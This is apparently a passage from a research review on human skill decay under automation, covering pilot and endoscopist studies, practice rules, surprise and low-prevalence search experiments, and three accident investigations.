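Teams may need individual practice as well as team practice. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, trained 81 students in teams of three on a simulated oil-rig rescue and brought them back after an average of 73 days. Teams lost less skill when their members first did a rescue alone, handling every role, than when they began with a team rescue. Team practice helped individual performance much less. A yearly exercise for the whole crew could therefore leave a weakness uncorrected that a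 few minutes of solo practice would have fixed.

### Relearning is faster than learning

People who have lost a skill usually recover it much faster than they first learned it. In a 1972 review that Gawron describes, people typically regained their former level in less than half as many trials as they first needed. In a study of lapsed pilots, commercial pilots needed 25 minutes of instruction on the ground and an hour and a half in the air to become proficient again. Private pilots needed about twice as long on the ground and two and a half hours in the air.

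Forgotten training is still useful. A hospital that brings back a nurse after a year's leave, or an airline that recalls a pilot, can restore most of the lost skill with little retraining if it knows in advance when the person will need it. Operators who supervise automation seldom get that warning. An operator who could recover the procedure in three attempts has only one when the automation fails, and that first attempt will be poor.

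### Skill that fades on the job

Retention studies follow people who have stopped doing a task, but people who work with automation keep doing part of the job while a machine does the rest. A pilot on a long flight still practises radio calls, planning and monitoring, but may steer by hand for only a few minutes. Bainbridge predicted that manual skill would deteriorate in such jobs. Later studies of pilots suggest that some parts of manual flying deteriorate more than others.

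*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises a simulator study by Casner and colleagues (2014), in which airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation had kept their hand-flying better than the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of where the aircraft is and deciding what to do next. This fits the 1998 review, in which mental tasks faded more than physical ones. It suggests that an hour of steering practice may restore the part of the skill that had faded least.

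Pilots who have practiced recently also tend to fly better by hand. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precise manual approach. Recent flying predicted their performance better than total experience or time since flight school. Ebbatson and colleagues found a similar link in 2010. So a captain with 15,000 hours may fly a manual approach less well than a junior colleague who flew several last month.

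These studies did not assign pilots to fly more or less, so part of the link may exist because pilots who fly well by hand choose to do it more often. Given the experiments on practice, practice probably accounts for some of the link.

### Endoscopists after the arrival of AI

A study of colonoscopy raised the same worry in medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened in four Polish centres when the software was switched off.

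The centres introduced the software at the end of 2021, and from then on the date of each examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 examinations done without the software in the three months after. The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a difference of 6.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

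The doctors had probably not lost skill in the sense that the retention studies measure. All 19 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In the three months after the software arrived, they still did almost half of their examinations without it, so they kept practising. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without AI. If so, a refresher course on recognising adenomas would address the wrong problem, because the doctors could still recognise them but were searching less carefully.

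The fall may also have come from a change in the patients rather than in the doctors. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. But more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas than women, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

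Results from the days when the software was on add to the doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of those examinations, also below the 28.4 per cent they had found without the software a few months earlier. In randomised trials, such software raises detection by about eight percentage points on average. Either the doctors had become less careful even with the software running, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues think an effect on the doctors is more likely. They add that this effect may have made AI look better than it is in earlier trials, by lowering the performance of the doctors who worked without it.

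Two further details weaken the case for serious harm. The centre with the highest detection rate beforehand, 39.7 per cent, had the largest fall, as one would expect if that rate reflected an unusually good three months. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination also did not change. These are the adenomas most likely to become cancer, but they were so rare that the study could easily have missed a real decline.

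*Augmentation or erosion* reviewed the literature and found that only this study gave direct evidence that clinical AI weakens unaided performance. A prospective Norwegian trial has since reported a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

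| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed reliably between the first phase and the last. Among experienced doctors, the data fit anything from a fall of about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp to a small rise. The odds fell by about 31 per cent in the Polish study, so a loss of that size is unlikely in the Norwegian trial's clinics, but a smaller one is possible. The inexperienced doctors' results are harder to interpret because an average of about 17 months passed between their first phase and their last. They were still learning during that time, and their improvement could have hidden a loss.

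The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect disappears once doctors stop using the software. A lapse of attention would disappear then, but a real loss of skill might too, because the doctors would relearn quickly once they had to find every polyp themselves.

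A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed endoscopists for three years after AI arrived and found no decline in their unaided detection. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. So far, one study has produced a worrying result, which has several rival explanations, and two later studies have found no decline.

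### Rules that require practice

Some regulators set minimum practice requirements instead of leaving practice to the employer. Gan and Gan describe two American rules. To keep an active licence, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job. To fly passengers, an airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and three landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days.

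The intervals are reasonable. In the 2025 review, people who went three months without practice kept, on average, between two thirds and four fifths of what they had gained from training. It is less clear that the rules cover the right skills. Three landings refresh aircraft handling skills, which seem to last fairly well. A pilot can meet the requirement on three uneventful flights and never have to navigate without the automation or work out why an instrument has failed.

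A reactor operator's shifts have a similar weakness, because they give no practice at handling a fault if nothing goes wrong. Fifty-six hours in the control room do keep an operator familiar with the plant and its current state, which Bainbridge thought essential for anyone who might have to take over. The American rules partly make up for the lack of practice by requiring a yearly operating test and yearly rehearsal of specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. This is much closer to handling a real fault, although a year is a long gap if skill at emergency procedures fades as fast as it did in the spacecraft experiments.

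A regulator also has to know whether the practice takes place. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to include more hand-flying in training and ordinary flights because manual handling errors had increased. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA had no procedure to ensure that pilots kept up their hand-flying and could not easily find out how much of it they did.

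Counting practice is easier than testing what people can do, but it can be falsely reassuring. Gan and Gan argue that a requirement should start from the errors staff must be able to detect without the machine. The Polish endoscopists did hundreds of unaided examinations in three months, enough to satisfy almost any minimum-practice rule, but their unaided detection rate still fell. If the cause was a loss of attention, a hospital could have discovered the problem only by measuring what they found.

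## Simulator and search studies: practised emergencies and unexpected ones

People who have recently rehearsed an emergency may still mishandle a real one, because it can look very different from the rehearsal. Repeating the same rehearsal in refresher training does not help with this. Researchers have studied the problem in flight simulators, by presenting familiar emergencies without warning, and in visual search tasks, by varying how often the target appears.

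### What a rehearsal leaves out

Simulator checks are standardised, so pilots often know what will go wrong and roughly when. The instructor usually presents one fault at a time, and nobody in the simulator can get hurt.

Each of these differences removes part of the real task. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail practises responding to the failure but not noticing or diagnosing it. Pilots who face only one fault at a time don't practise deciding which problem to deal with first, or handling a fault that blocks the usual remedy for another. Because they are in no danger, they also don't learn to think while afraid.

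Rehearsals may also cover the wrong events. When pilots practise abandoning a take-off, the reason is usually a failed engine. In Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World*, the retired captain Patrick Veillette says he found 175 reports in a NASA safety database of business jets abandoning a take-off at high speed. Engine trouble caused only two. A burst tyre is about four times as likely as an engine failure, and it produces noises and vibrations that many pilots have never experienced. Boeing engineers who analysed 69 abandoned take-offs found that the crew had misread the cause in just over half.

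Veillette thinks training for every possible cause isn't feasible. But training can help with events nobody has rehearsed. In 2006 a glider hit a business jet over Nevada, destroying the jet's instrument panel, tearing off part of a wing and disabling an engine. The crew still landed safely. Veillette credits the priorities pilots learn for any emergency, which are to control the aircraft first, then steer it somewhere safe, then talk to air traffic control. One success is weak evidence of how often such general training works, but it fits Bainbridge's advice to teach strategies for faults that no one can simulate.

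### The same emergency with and without warning

In a 2013 study, *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, the NASA research psychologist Steve Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams measured how predictability affected pilots' responses to emergencies. Eighteen working Boeing 747 pilots flew a high-fidelity simulator and faced three emergencies that airlines already train for: a stall, an engine failure on take-off and wind shear (a sudden change in the wind that is especially dangerous near the ground). They faced these both as training normally presents them and in less predictable circumstances.

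The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society press release *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports that all 18 pilots responded correctly to the familiar versions of the emergencies. When the same emergencies came in an unfamiliar form, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* reports that they also took longer to respond and carried out the procedures less correctly, and that their actions varied more between pilots.

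Skill decay cannot explain these errors, because the same pilots performed the procedures perfectly when they knew what was coming. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots had learned a routine. They knew what to do once they had identified the emergency, but the usual drills had given them little practice in identifying it. Geven said that people have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many possible forms. If he is right, an airline that responded to such errors with more of the same drills would be giving its pilots practice in what they had already mastered.

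The researchers did not check how surprised the pilots were, so the unfamiliar versions may have caused errors by surprising them, by being harder to recognise or by being harder to fly. The study also had no untrained pilots for comparison, so the errors don't show that the training was useless.

### Practice with less warning

Casner advised varying the drills and sometimes taking trainees by surprise. Annemarie Landman and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research institute TNO, tested this advice in an experiment published in 2018. Their results are the best evidence that better practice can narrow the difference in performance between rehearsed and unexpected emergencies.

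Twenty airline pilots practised on a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, which handled differently from their usual jets. When one engine of such an aircraft loses power, the other pulls it into a turn and a roll. The pilot can counter this with the rudder and other control surfaces, but these need fast-moving air to work. If the aircraft flies slower than about 80 knots with the working engine at high power, the controls can no longer hold it level. A pilot might instinctively add power when an aircraft is getting too slow, but doing so at that point makes the roll worse.

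Both groups flew 14 short practice runs, about 30 minutes in total, with engine and rudder failures. Before each new exercise, the ten pilots in the predictable group learned what would fail and how to respond, and they then repeated the exercise. The ten in the other group heard only that something would go wrong, and got the explanation after their first attempt. For this group, the researchers also mixed the types of failure and varied the timing, the wind and the side of the aircraft affected.

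The main test took place at a different simulated airport. The right engine gradually lost power after each pilot began the take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised both failures separately but never together, and nobody had shown them how to land with both. They had to work out that they should keep their speed up or use little power on the way down.

| Result of the surprise test | Predictable practice | Unpredictable, varied practice |
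|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average throttle on slowing to 80 knots | 56% | 19% |

This is a very large benefit from half an hour of practice that took no extra simulator time. With only ten pilots in each group, the true difference in successful landings could be anywhere from about 27 to 87 percentage points, but even the lower figure would matter to an airline. The assignment was not entirely random, because the researchers moved two instructors and a pilot with extra light-aircraft experience into the predictable group to balance the groups. If anything, this should have helped the predictable group, which did worse.

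Other results suggest that the varied practice taught pilots how the aircraft behaves rather than how to cope with surprises in general. The varied group found the failures easier to understand than the predictable group did, and three pilots in the predictable group mistakenly added power as they lost control. But the two groups did about equally well in another surprise test, in which the displayed airspeed gradually fell below the true speed. Both took about two minutes to identify the fault. The benefit was therefore limited to the principle that the varied group had practised. Similarly, the Berlin students who had practised with missed alarms were no better at catching wrong diagnoses.

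Pilots in the varied group took longer to identify the failures during practice because they had to work them out for themselves. A training department that judged the courses by how smoothly the sessions went would therefore have wrongly preferred the predictable one.

The experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts. The pilots took the surprise test in the same session as the practice, with only a few other simulator exercises in between, whereas airlines need the benefit to last until the next refresher. The experiment also changed predictability and variety together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Instructors could announce each failure in advance with little loss only if most of the benefit came from variety.

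### Startle, surprise and misdiagnosis

A pilot may respond badly to an unexpected failure because they were shocked, expected something else, or calmly reached the wrong conclusion, and each cause needs a different remedy.

*Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), a review for the FAA, distinguishes startle from surprise. Startle is an automatic bodily reaction to a sudden, intense event, as when a windscreen cracks and the pilot winces and blinks, and it ends within seconds at most. Surprise is a response to something that violates the pilot's expectations, and it lasts longer. The review's example is an aircraft that stalls at high altitude on autopilot because the engines are giving too little thrust, while a distracted pilot thinks everything is normal. A slow decline can surprise a pilot as much as an explosion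 can.

Pilots can misdiagnose a problem without feeling surprised. For example, a pilot who mistakes a burst tyre for an engine failure may feel no surprise, because pilots learn to expect engine failures in the simulator.

In Kinney's (2018) University of Otago thesis, *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise*, students and pilots (private and commercial) faced an engine failure and a stall in a simulator, sometimes expected and sometimes not. Both groups did worse when the emergency was unexpected. During the unexpected engine failure, the pilots' hearts beat faster, their pupils widened and their attention narrowed to a few instruments. During the unexpected stall, their eye movements suggested that they had not recognised what was happening. Pilots with stronger physical reactions did not perform worse, so learning to stay calm would probably not have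 prevented most of the errors.

More recently, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of startle in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. Twenty-six professional pilots flew eight scenarios, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and two uneventful flights, while listening to a series of numbers and clicking a button once for odd and twice for even. Slower clicks meant that flying left them with less attention to spare. Afterwards, the pilots rated how startled and how surprised they had been from 1 to 5.

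Pilots responded about 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point on their startle ratings. Surprise had no reliable effect after controlling for startle and differences between scenarios. Pilots responded about 330 milliseconds more slowly during the engine failure than during a normal take-off. They rated the failure about 1.6 points more startling, which would account for roughly 80 of those milliseconds. Most of the rest presumably came from having to control the aircraft. The lightning strike was the most startling event, but it required no action and its effect faded quickly.

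Chen and colleagues recommend training that targets startle, but Hancock and colleagues do not, because incident surveys suggest that startle has only a small effect. The numbers in the experiment fit the more sceptical view better, although startle may be milder in a simulator than in a real emergency. Some researchers think the effects can last much longer than the reflex. In a Flight Safety Foundation article, the researcher Gillen cites estimates that a strong startle can impair thinking for up to 30 seconds.

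Hancock and colleagues also describe a technique for recovering from startle. Pilots sit back and breathe deeply, say aloud what they can see, hear and feel, and then question the information and assumptions behind any decision. Nineteen pilots who learned it handled unexpected events better in an evaluation. At a later follow-up, however, only a small share of those who had met an unexpected situation at work had used it. The technique is hardest to remember when one is surprised, and some of the pilots' colleagues had never learned it.

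Surprise is a more promising target for training because it depends on what the person knows. It is also common. *Human Factors Associated with Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation* searched 38,655 reports in the NASA database and found words related to startle or surprise in 6.8 per cent of them. People mostly file these reports when something has gone wrong, so the share of all flights must be much lower. *Managing the Startle and Surprise Effect*, a review for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), found that almost anything can trigger surprise, including an instruction from air traffic control or the behaviour of the automation. It concludes that training must be general enough to transfer from one event to another. Landman's results show that this will be hard, since half an hour of varied practice with engines and rudders did not help pilots with a faulty airspeed display.

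### Response times in the simulator and in the air

Participants in a simulator expect a test, even when they do not know what it will be. Landman's pilots had already dealt with 14 practice failures and a false airspeed reading, so another failure is unlikely to have shocked them. On average, they rated the events in the main test as only moderately surprising. A crew that has had months of uneventful flights has no such warning. People are probably less prepared for real emergencies than these experiments suggest, although real danger also gives them a stronger reason to concentrate.

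David Woods of Ohio State University told Aviation Week that pilots tend to respond faster in simulators than in real events, and that a response that takes five to ten seconds in a simulator might take twice as long in flight. This is an experienced researcher's estimate, which is weaker evidence than a measurement.

As evidence that pilots react more slowly in real emergencies than in simulators, Aviation Week cites flight-recorder data from eight real abandoned take-offs, in which pilots took between 4.1 and 9.2 seconds to react, with an average of 6.5. These times are about the same as the simulator times that Woods mentioned, so they don't show that pilots were slower. They don't rule it out either, because there are no simulator times for the same eight events. A fair comparison would take faults that crews had met in service, reproduce each one in a simulator without warning the crew,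 and compare the reaction times.

After a helicopter crashed in Missouri in 2011, investigators used a simulator to study what happens when that model loses its engine at cruising speed. They concluded that the pilot must make two control movements together within about two seconds, or the helicopter cannot be recovered. Test pilots who did this landed safely. When the investigators tried only one of the movements, the simulated helicopter hit the ground in less than five seconds. Practising for exactly this failure might make the response fast enough, but a pilot who needs even three seconds to recognise it will crash. Bainbridge thought the response to failures much like this one had to be automatic.

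### Missing what is rarely there

Expectation is easier to study in visual search, where researchers can control how often a target appears. Airport screeners look for weapons in X-ray images of bags, and radiologists look for tumours in mammograms. Nearly all of these images contain no target. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, breast screening in North America finds about three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened.

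Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did. When tools were rare, people also decided much more quickly that an image contained none. Researchers call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

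Later studies found similar errors for even rarer targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items in luggage. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared in more than 1 per cent of searches, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15 per cent, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of this difference may be because players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like.

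People could miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from harmless objects, or because they demand stronger evidence before they report one. Psychologists use signal detection theory to distinguish these two explanations. A person's *sensitivity*, d′, measures how well they can tell images with targets from harmless images. Their *criterion*, c, measures how much evidence they need before they report a target. In the simplest version of the theory, the share of targets they find is Φ(d′/2 − c), and the share of harmless images they wrongly report is Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ(x) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of x.

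Suppose a screener with a d′ of 2 checks 10,000 bags, of which 100 contain a weapon.

| Criterion (c) | Weapons missed | Harmless bags stopped | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1,571 | 1,587 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 661 | 692 |
| 1 | 50 | 225 | 275 |

The screener's eyesight and knowledge are the same in every row, but the number of missed weapons triples as the criterion rises. The strictest criterion also produces the fewest total errors, which explains why people drift towards it when targets are rare. As in Moray's argument about monitoring, this drift is sensible if all errors are equally serious, but at an airport, missing a weapon is far worse than opening a bag unnecessarily.

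The evidence points strongly to a change in criterion. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), while their sensitivity did not change reliably. Some shift appears in study after study, but its true size may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects and the researchers could not get usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

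Rarity affects professional searchers too. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, who included radiologists and airport screeners. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, researchers who tested radiologists at a hospital estimate that rarity may account for about half of the cancers that screening misses. They also argue that people have little voluntary control over the effect, so reminding themselves that a rare target is important does not help much.

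More training in what tumours look like could raise a radiologist's sensitivity, which would reduce misses at any given criterion, but it would not stop the criterion from rising when months of work contain almost no tumours. Training may have the same limit for people who supervise reliable automation, such as the students who missed a single failure late in a session. The comparison is imperfect, because a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, whereas a supervisor may have only a moment to catch a warning sign. For that kind of monitoring, Hancock and colleagues say that training is possible but inadvisable, and recommend designing the task so that people do not have to watch for rare signals.

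### Changing what searchers expect

If rarity raises the criterion, making targets temporarily common should lower it. Wolfe's group tried this by inserting short bursts of searches with many targets between longer periods in which targets were rare. People got feedback on their accuracy after each search in a burst, but not at other times. According to Caruso and colleagues, this made people more willing to report a target, and the change persisted when targets became rare again.

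This is a form of training that changes how often people expect to find a weapon or tumour, without teaching them anything about either. An employer could run such a burst at the start of each shift. The experiments show that the effect carries over into the searches that follow, but not that it would last for weeks after a course.

The bursts also lead screeners to stop more harmless bags, because they become readier to report a target. In the table above, a screener whose criterion falls from 1 to 0.5 catches 19 more weapons and opens 436 more harmless bags, or about 23 for each extra weapon. An airport might accept that rate, but with one weapon in 100,000 bags instead of one in 100, the screener would open about 23,000 harmless bags for each extra weapon, which an airport could hardly manage.

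Feedback can also do harm if targets stay rare. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion rose more in studies that told people after every search whether they were right than in studies that gave no feedback. When nearly every image is empty, the feedback mostly confirms that people were right to report nothing. An employer who introduced such feedback to keep staff alert could make them miss more targets. Many laboratory studies used this kind of feedback, so they may overstate the effect in jobs where staff rarely learn whether they were right. They may also understate it in breast screening, because most of them made targets appear in 2 to 5 per cent of images, far more often than in screening, and the effect grows as targets become rarer.

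Changing the task can also help, at least when the search is easy. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), found that many misses were hasty responses. People had pressed the "no target" key so often that they pressed it again before they could stop themselves. When the researchers added a key for correcting the last answer, people missed far fewer targets without any training. In later studies with harder searches, the option to correct an answer made only a marginal difference, according to *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*. A correction key cannot help someone who has not seen the target, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look directly at fewer objects when targets are rare.

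A hospital could also plant images of known cancers among its ordinary screening cases, so that targets never become so rare. Staff would not know which images were tests, which would avoid the main weakness of simulator studies. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting images gave no better sensitivity than screening the images twice. Both methods take extra time, but double screening spends all of it on real patients.

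## Accident investigations: what trained crews did when the design misled them

Accident investigations examine failures that professionals faced without warning and with lives at stake. Confusing equipment and gaps in training both contributed to the accidents of the Royal Majesty, Air France Flight 447 and the USS John S. McCain. Investigators recorded enough detail for us to ask whether better equipment alone would probably have prevented each one, and whether better training alone would have.

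### Royal Majesty: 33 hours without a satellite signal

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost business cost about $7 million. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the trouble began with an antenna cable.

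The cable came apart about 52 minutes after the ship left port, and the satellite receiver lost its signal. The receiver automatically switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading but does not account for drift. Wind and current then pushed the ship west at about half a nautical mile an hour for more than 33 hours.

Several design defects hid the change. The receiver chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and then displayed the small letters "DR" and "SOL" on a screen in the chart room, behind the officers' usual seat. It could also trigger a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to look for the mark because they expected a failed receiver to send either no position or one that never changed. The electronic map kept showing the ship exactly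 on its route.

Another alarm should have caught the error. It was set to sound whenever the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate. Once the receiver was using dead reckoning too, both estimates came from the same speed and compass readings, so they agreed however far the ship drifted.

The officers were experienced sailors. The master had been at sea for 32 years and the chief officer for 24, but neither had worked with this kind of automated bridge before joining the ship. The second officer, who was on duty when the ship ran aground, had learned the system in three weeks on the job, with no classroom or simulator sessions and no exam. The autopilot's manufacturer sold a training course, but the cruise line had not bought it.

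On-the-job training gave the officers little practice with malfunctions. When something blocked the satellite signal for a few minutes, the map usually jumped about and the position alarm sounded, so the officers could reasonably but wrongly conclude that they would always notice a lost signal. The Berlin students whose aid missed alarms in training made a similar mistake when they kept trusting its diagnoses.

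Better design alone would probably have prevented the grounding, as the NTSB also concluded. Even connecting the external alarm would have alerted the officers about an hour after departure, leaving more than a day to correct the course. They had always responded to the loud position alarm, so they would probably have responded to this one.

It is less clear whether better training alone would have worked. An instructor could have unplugged the antenna and shown the officers how little happened. Judging by the laboratory experiments, this might well have made them check the receiver more often. But they testified that they already knew what "DR" and "SOL" meant and had seen both before. The manufacturer had also warned in its manual that a navigator may lose interest in overseeing a faultless system, and the master said he had read all the manuals.

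The officers had also learned long before to check a position against a second source. The ship carried Loran-C, a radio navigation system that showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems that evening and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with how far the ship had drifted by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but took the positions from the faulty receiver, so the plots repeated its error.

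Some of the last mistakes had little to do with ignorance. The second officer could not find a buoy that marked the route, but he told the master he had seen it because the receiver showed the ship on course. Lookouts reported red lights that should not have been visible from the route, and later blue and white water straight ahead, but he only acknowledged the reports and did nothing. The NTSB concluded that ordinary good watchkeeping would have avoided the grounding. A crew that kept watch as sailors are taught to could therefore have made up for this design, but it is uncertain whether more training would have made these officers do so.

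The NTSB recommended both training and design changes. It asked the cruise line to provide formal initial and recurrent training, and the manufacturers to provide equipment that compares independent position sources and alarms that keep sounding until someone silences them.

### Air France 447: a warning that stopped when the stall got worse

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot at 35,000 feet, with the captain resting and two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One co-pilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

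The behaviour of the stall warning was a second design defect, in addition to the icing of the probes. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, becomes too large. The aircraft's computers rejected angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, because the sensors need fast-moving air to work properly. On this flight the stall became so severe that the measured speed fell below that limit, and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again. It must have seemed to the pilots that lowering the nose was causing the problem. They also had no instrument that showed the angle of attack directly.

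*AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011), citing an interim report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, reported that the co-pilots had not been trained to handle the loss of airspeed readings at cruising altitude. They had practised it at low altitude, where the procedure calls for a steep climb away from the ground. In the thin air at cruising altitude, the same climb leads to a stall. The earlier practice may therefore have done harm, similar to what ICAO feared when pilots carry habits from one aircraft to another.

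Better training alone might well have prevented the crash. The pilots only had to hold a steady attitude and engine power for about a minute, until the probes cleared. Investigators studied 13 earlier flights on which crews of similar Airbus aircraft lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude, and all of those crews kept control. This crew would have needed only enough training to perform as well as they did.

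The type of training would have mattered, though. According to the BEA's *Final Report* (2012), the crew never connected the loss of airspeed with the procedure for it. The pilots in Casner's simulator study had the same difficulty when a familiar emergency took an unfamiliar form, so another drill announced in advance might not have helped. The BEA called for training that prepares crews for "unusual and unexpected" events (Werfelman, *Expect the Unexpected*, Flight Safety Foundation, 2012).

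Whether better design alone would have worked depends on the change. Ice-resistant probes would have prevented the whole sequence, and Air France had begun replacing the old ones but had not yet reached this aircraft. A more consistent stall warning is a less certain remedy, because the pilots had not recovered from the stall even though the warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It might have helped the captain more, because he returned to the cockpit within seconds of the warning stopping and so missed the best clue to what was wrong.

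The BEA made 25 new recommendations on both cockpit design and training, according to DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012). One was to review how the stall warning works at very low speeds, as Flying's *The Final Chapter* reported.

### USS John S. McCain: who has the wheel?

On 21 August 2017 the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. The ship's steering and engines were working, but the crew had lost track of which console controlled them.

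The destroyer's touchscreen bridge controls could pass steering and engine power from one console to another. The captain saw the helmsman struggling to steer and control the speed at once, so he ordered a second sailor at a neighbouring console to take over the speed. The steering moved to the second console as well, but neither sailor realised this, and the helmsman reported that he had lost steering. The ships collided three minutes and 19 seconds later. The table draws on an investigation for ProPublica by Miller, Rose and colleagues and on the official findings reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*.

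| What went wrong | How the equipment contributed | What the crew missed |
|---|---|---|
| The second console took over the steering | In backup mode, one console could take control without the other's consent, and only a small box of green text showed which one had it | Neither sailor realised that the second console had control |
| The two propellers ran at different speeds, which made the ship turn left faster | Moving control between consoles broke the link between the two throttles | The sailor slowed one propeller, and nobody noticed that the other had not slowed |
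| The crew took too long to regain steering | Each emergency button brought control to its own location, so pressing two of them moved it back and forth | Many sailors thought the button on the bridge sent control to the stern |

The crew had little training on the system. The chief petty officer who taught them had received at most an hour of instruction, and the helmsman had steered the ship alone only six times. Several sailors on the bridge had come from another warship whose steering controls were "significantly different", according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*. The written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between consoles.

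Better training alone would probably have prevented this collision. The NTSB concluded that the crew would have regained steering, and likely avoided the tanker, if they had pressed the emergency button on the bridge as soon as steering seemed to fail. The button always does the same thing, and Schneider and Shiffrin found that, with practice, people can do such consistent tasks with little effort. However, the sailors were acutely tired, and tired people can forget even a simple drill.

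Better design would probably have prevented it too. In the normal, computer-assisted mode, both sailors have to confirm a transfer of steering. The captain had switched to backup mode because he distrusted the automation, which had issued 63 alerts that month, mostly about steering. Backup mode didn't require confirmation, so that sailors elsewhere could take over if an attack destroyed the bridge. Removing that ability would make the ship more vulnerable in battle, but adding a large, clear sign of which console had control would not.

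NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) again recommends changes to both design and training. It asks the Navy to keep the system in computer-assisted mode except in emergencies, apply an established standard for human-centred design and rewrite its manuals. It also asks the Navy to require sailors to show that they can use every function, including the transfer of control.

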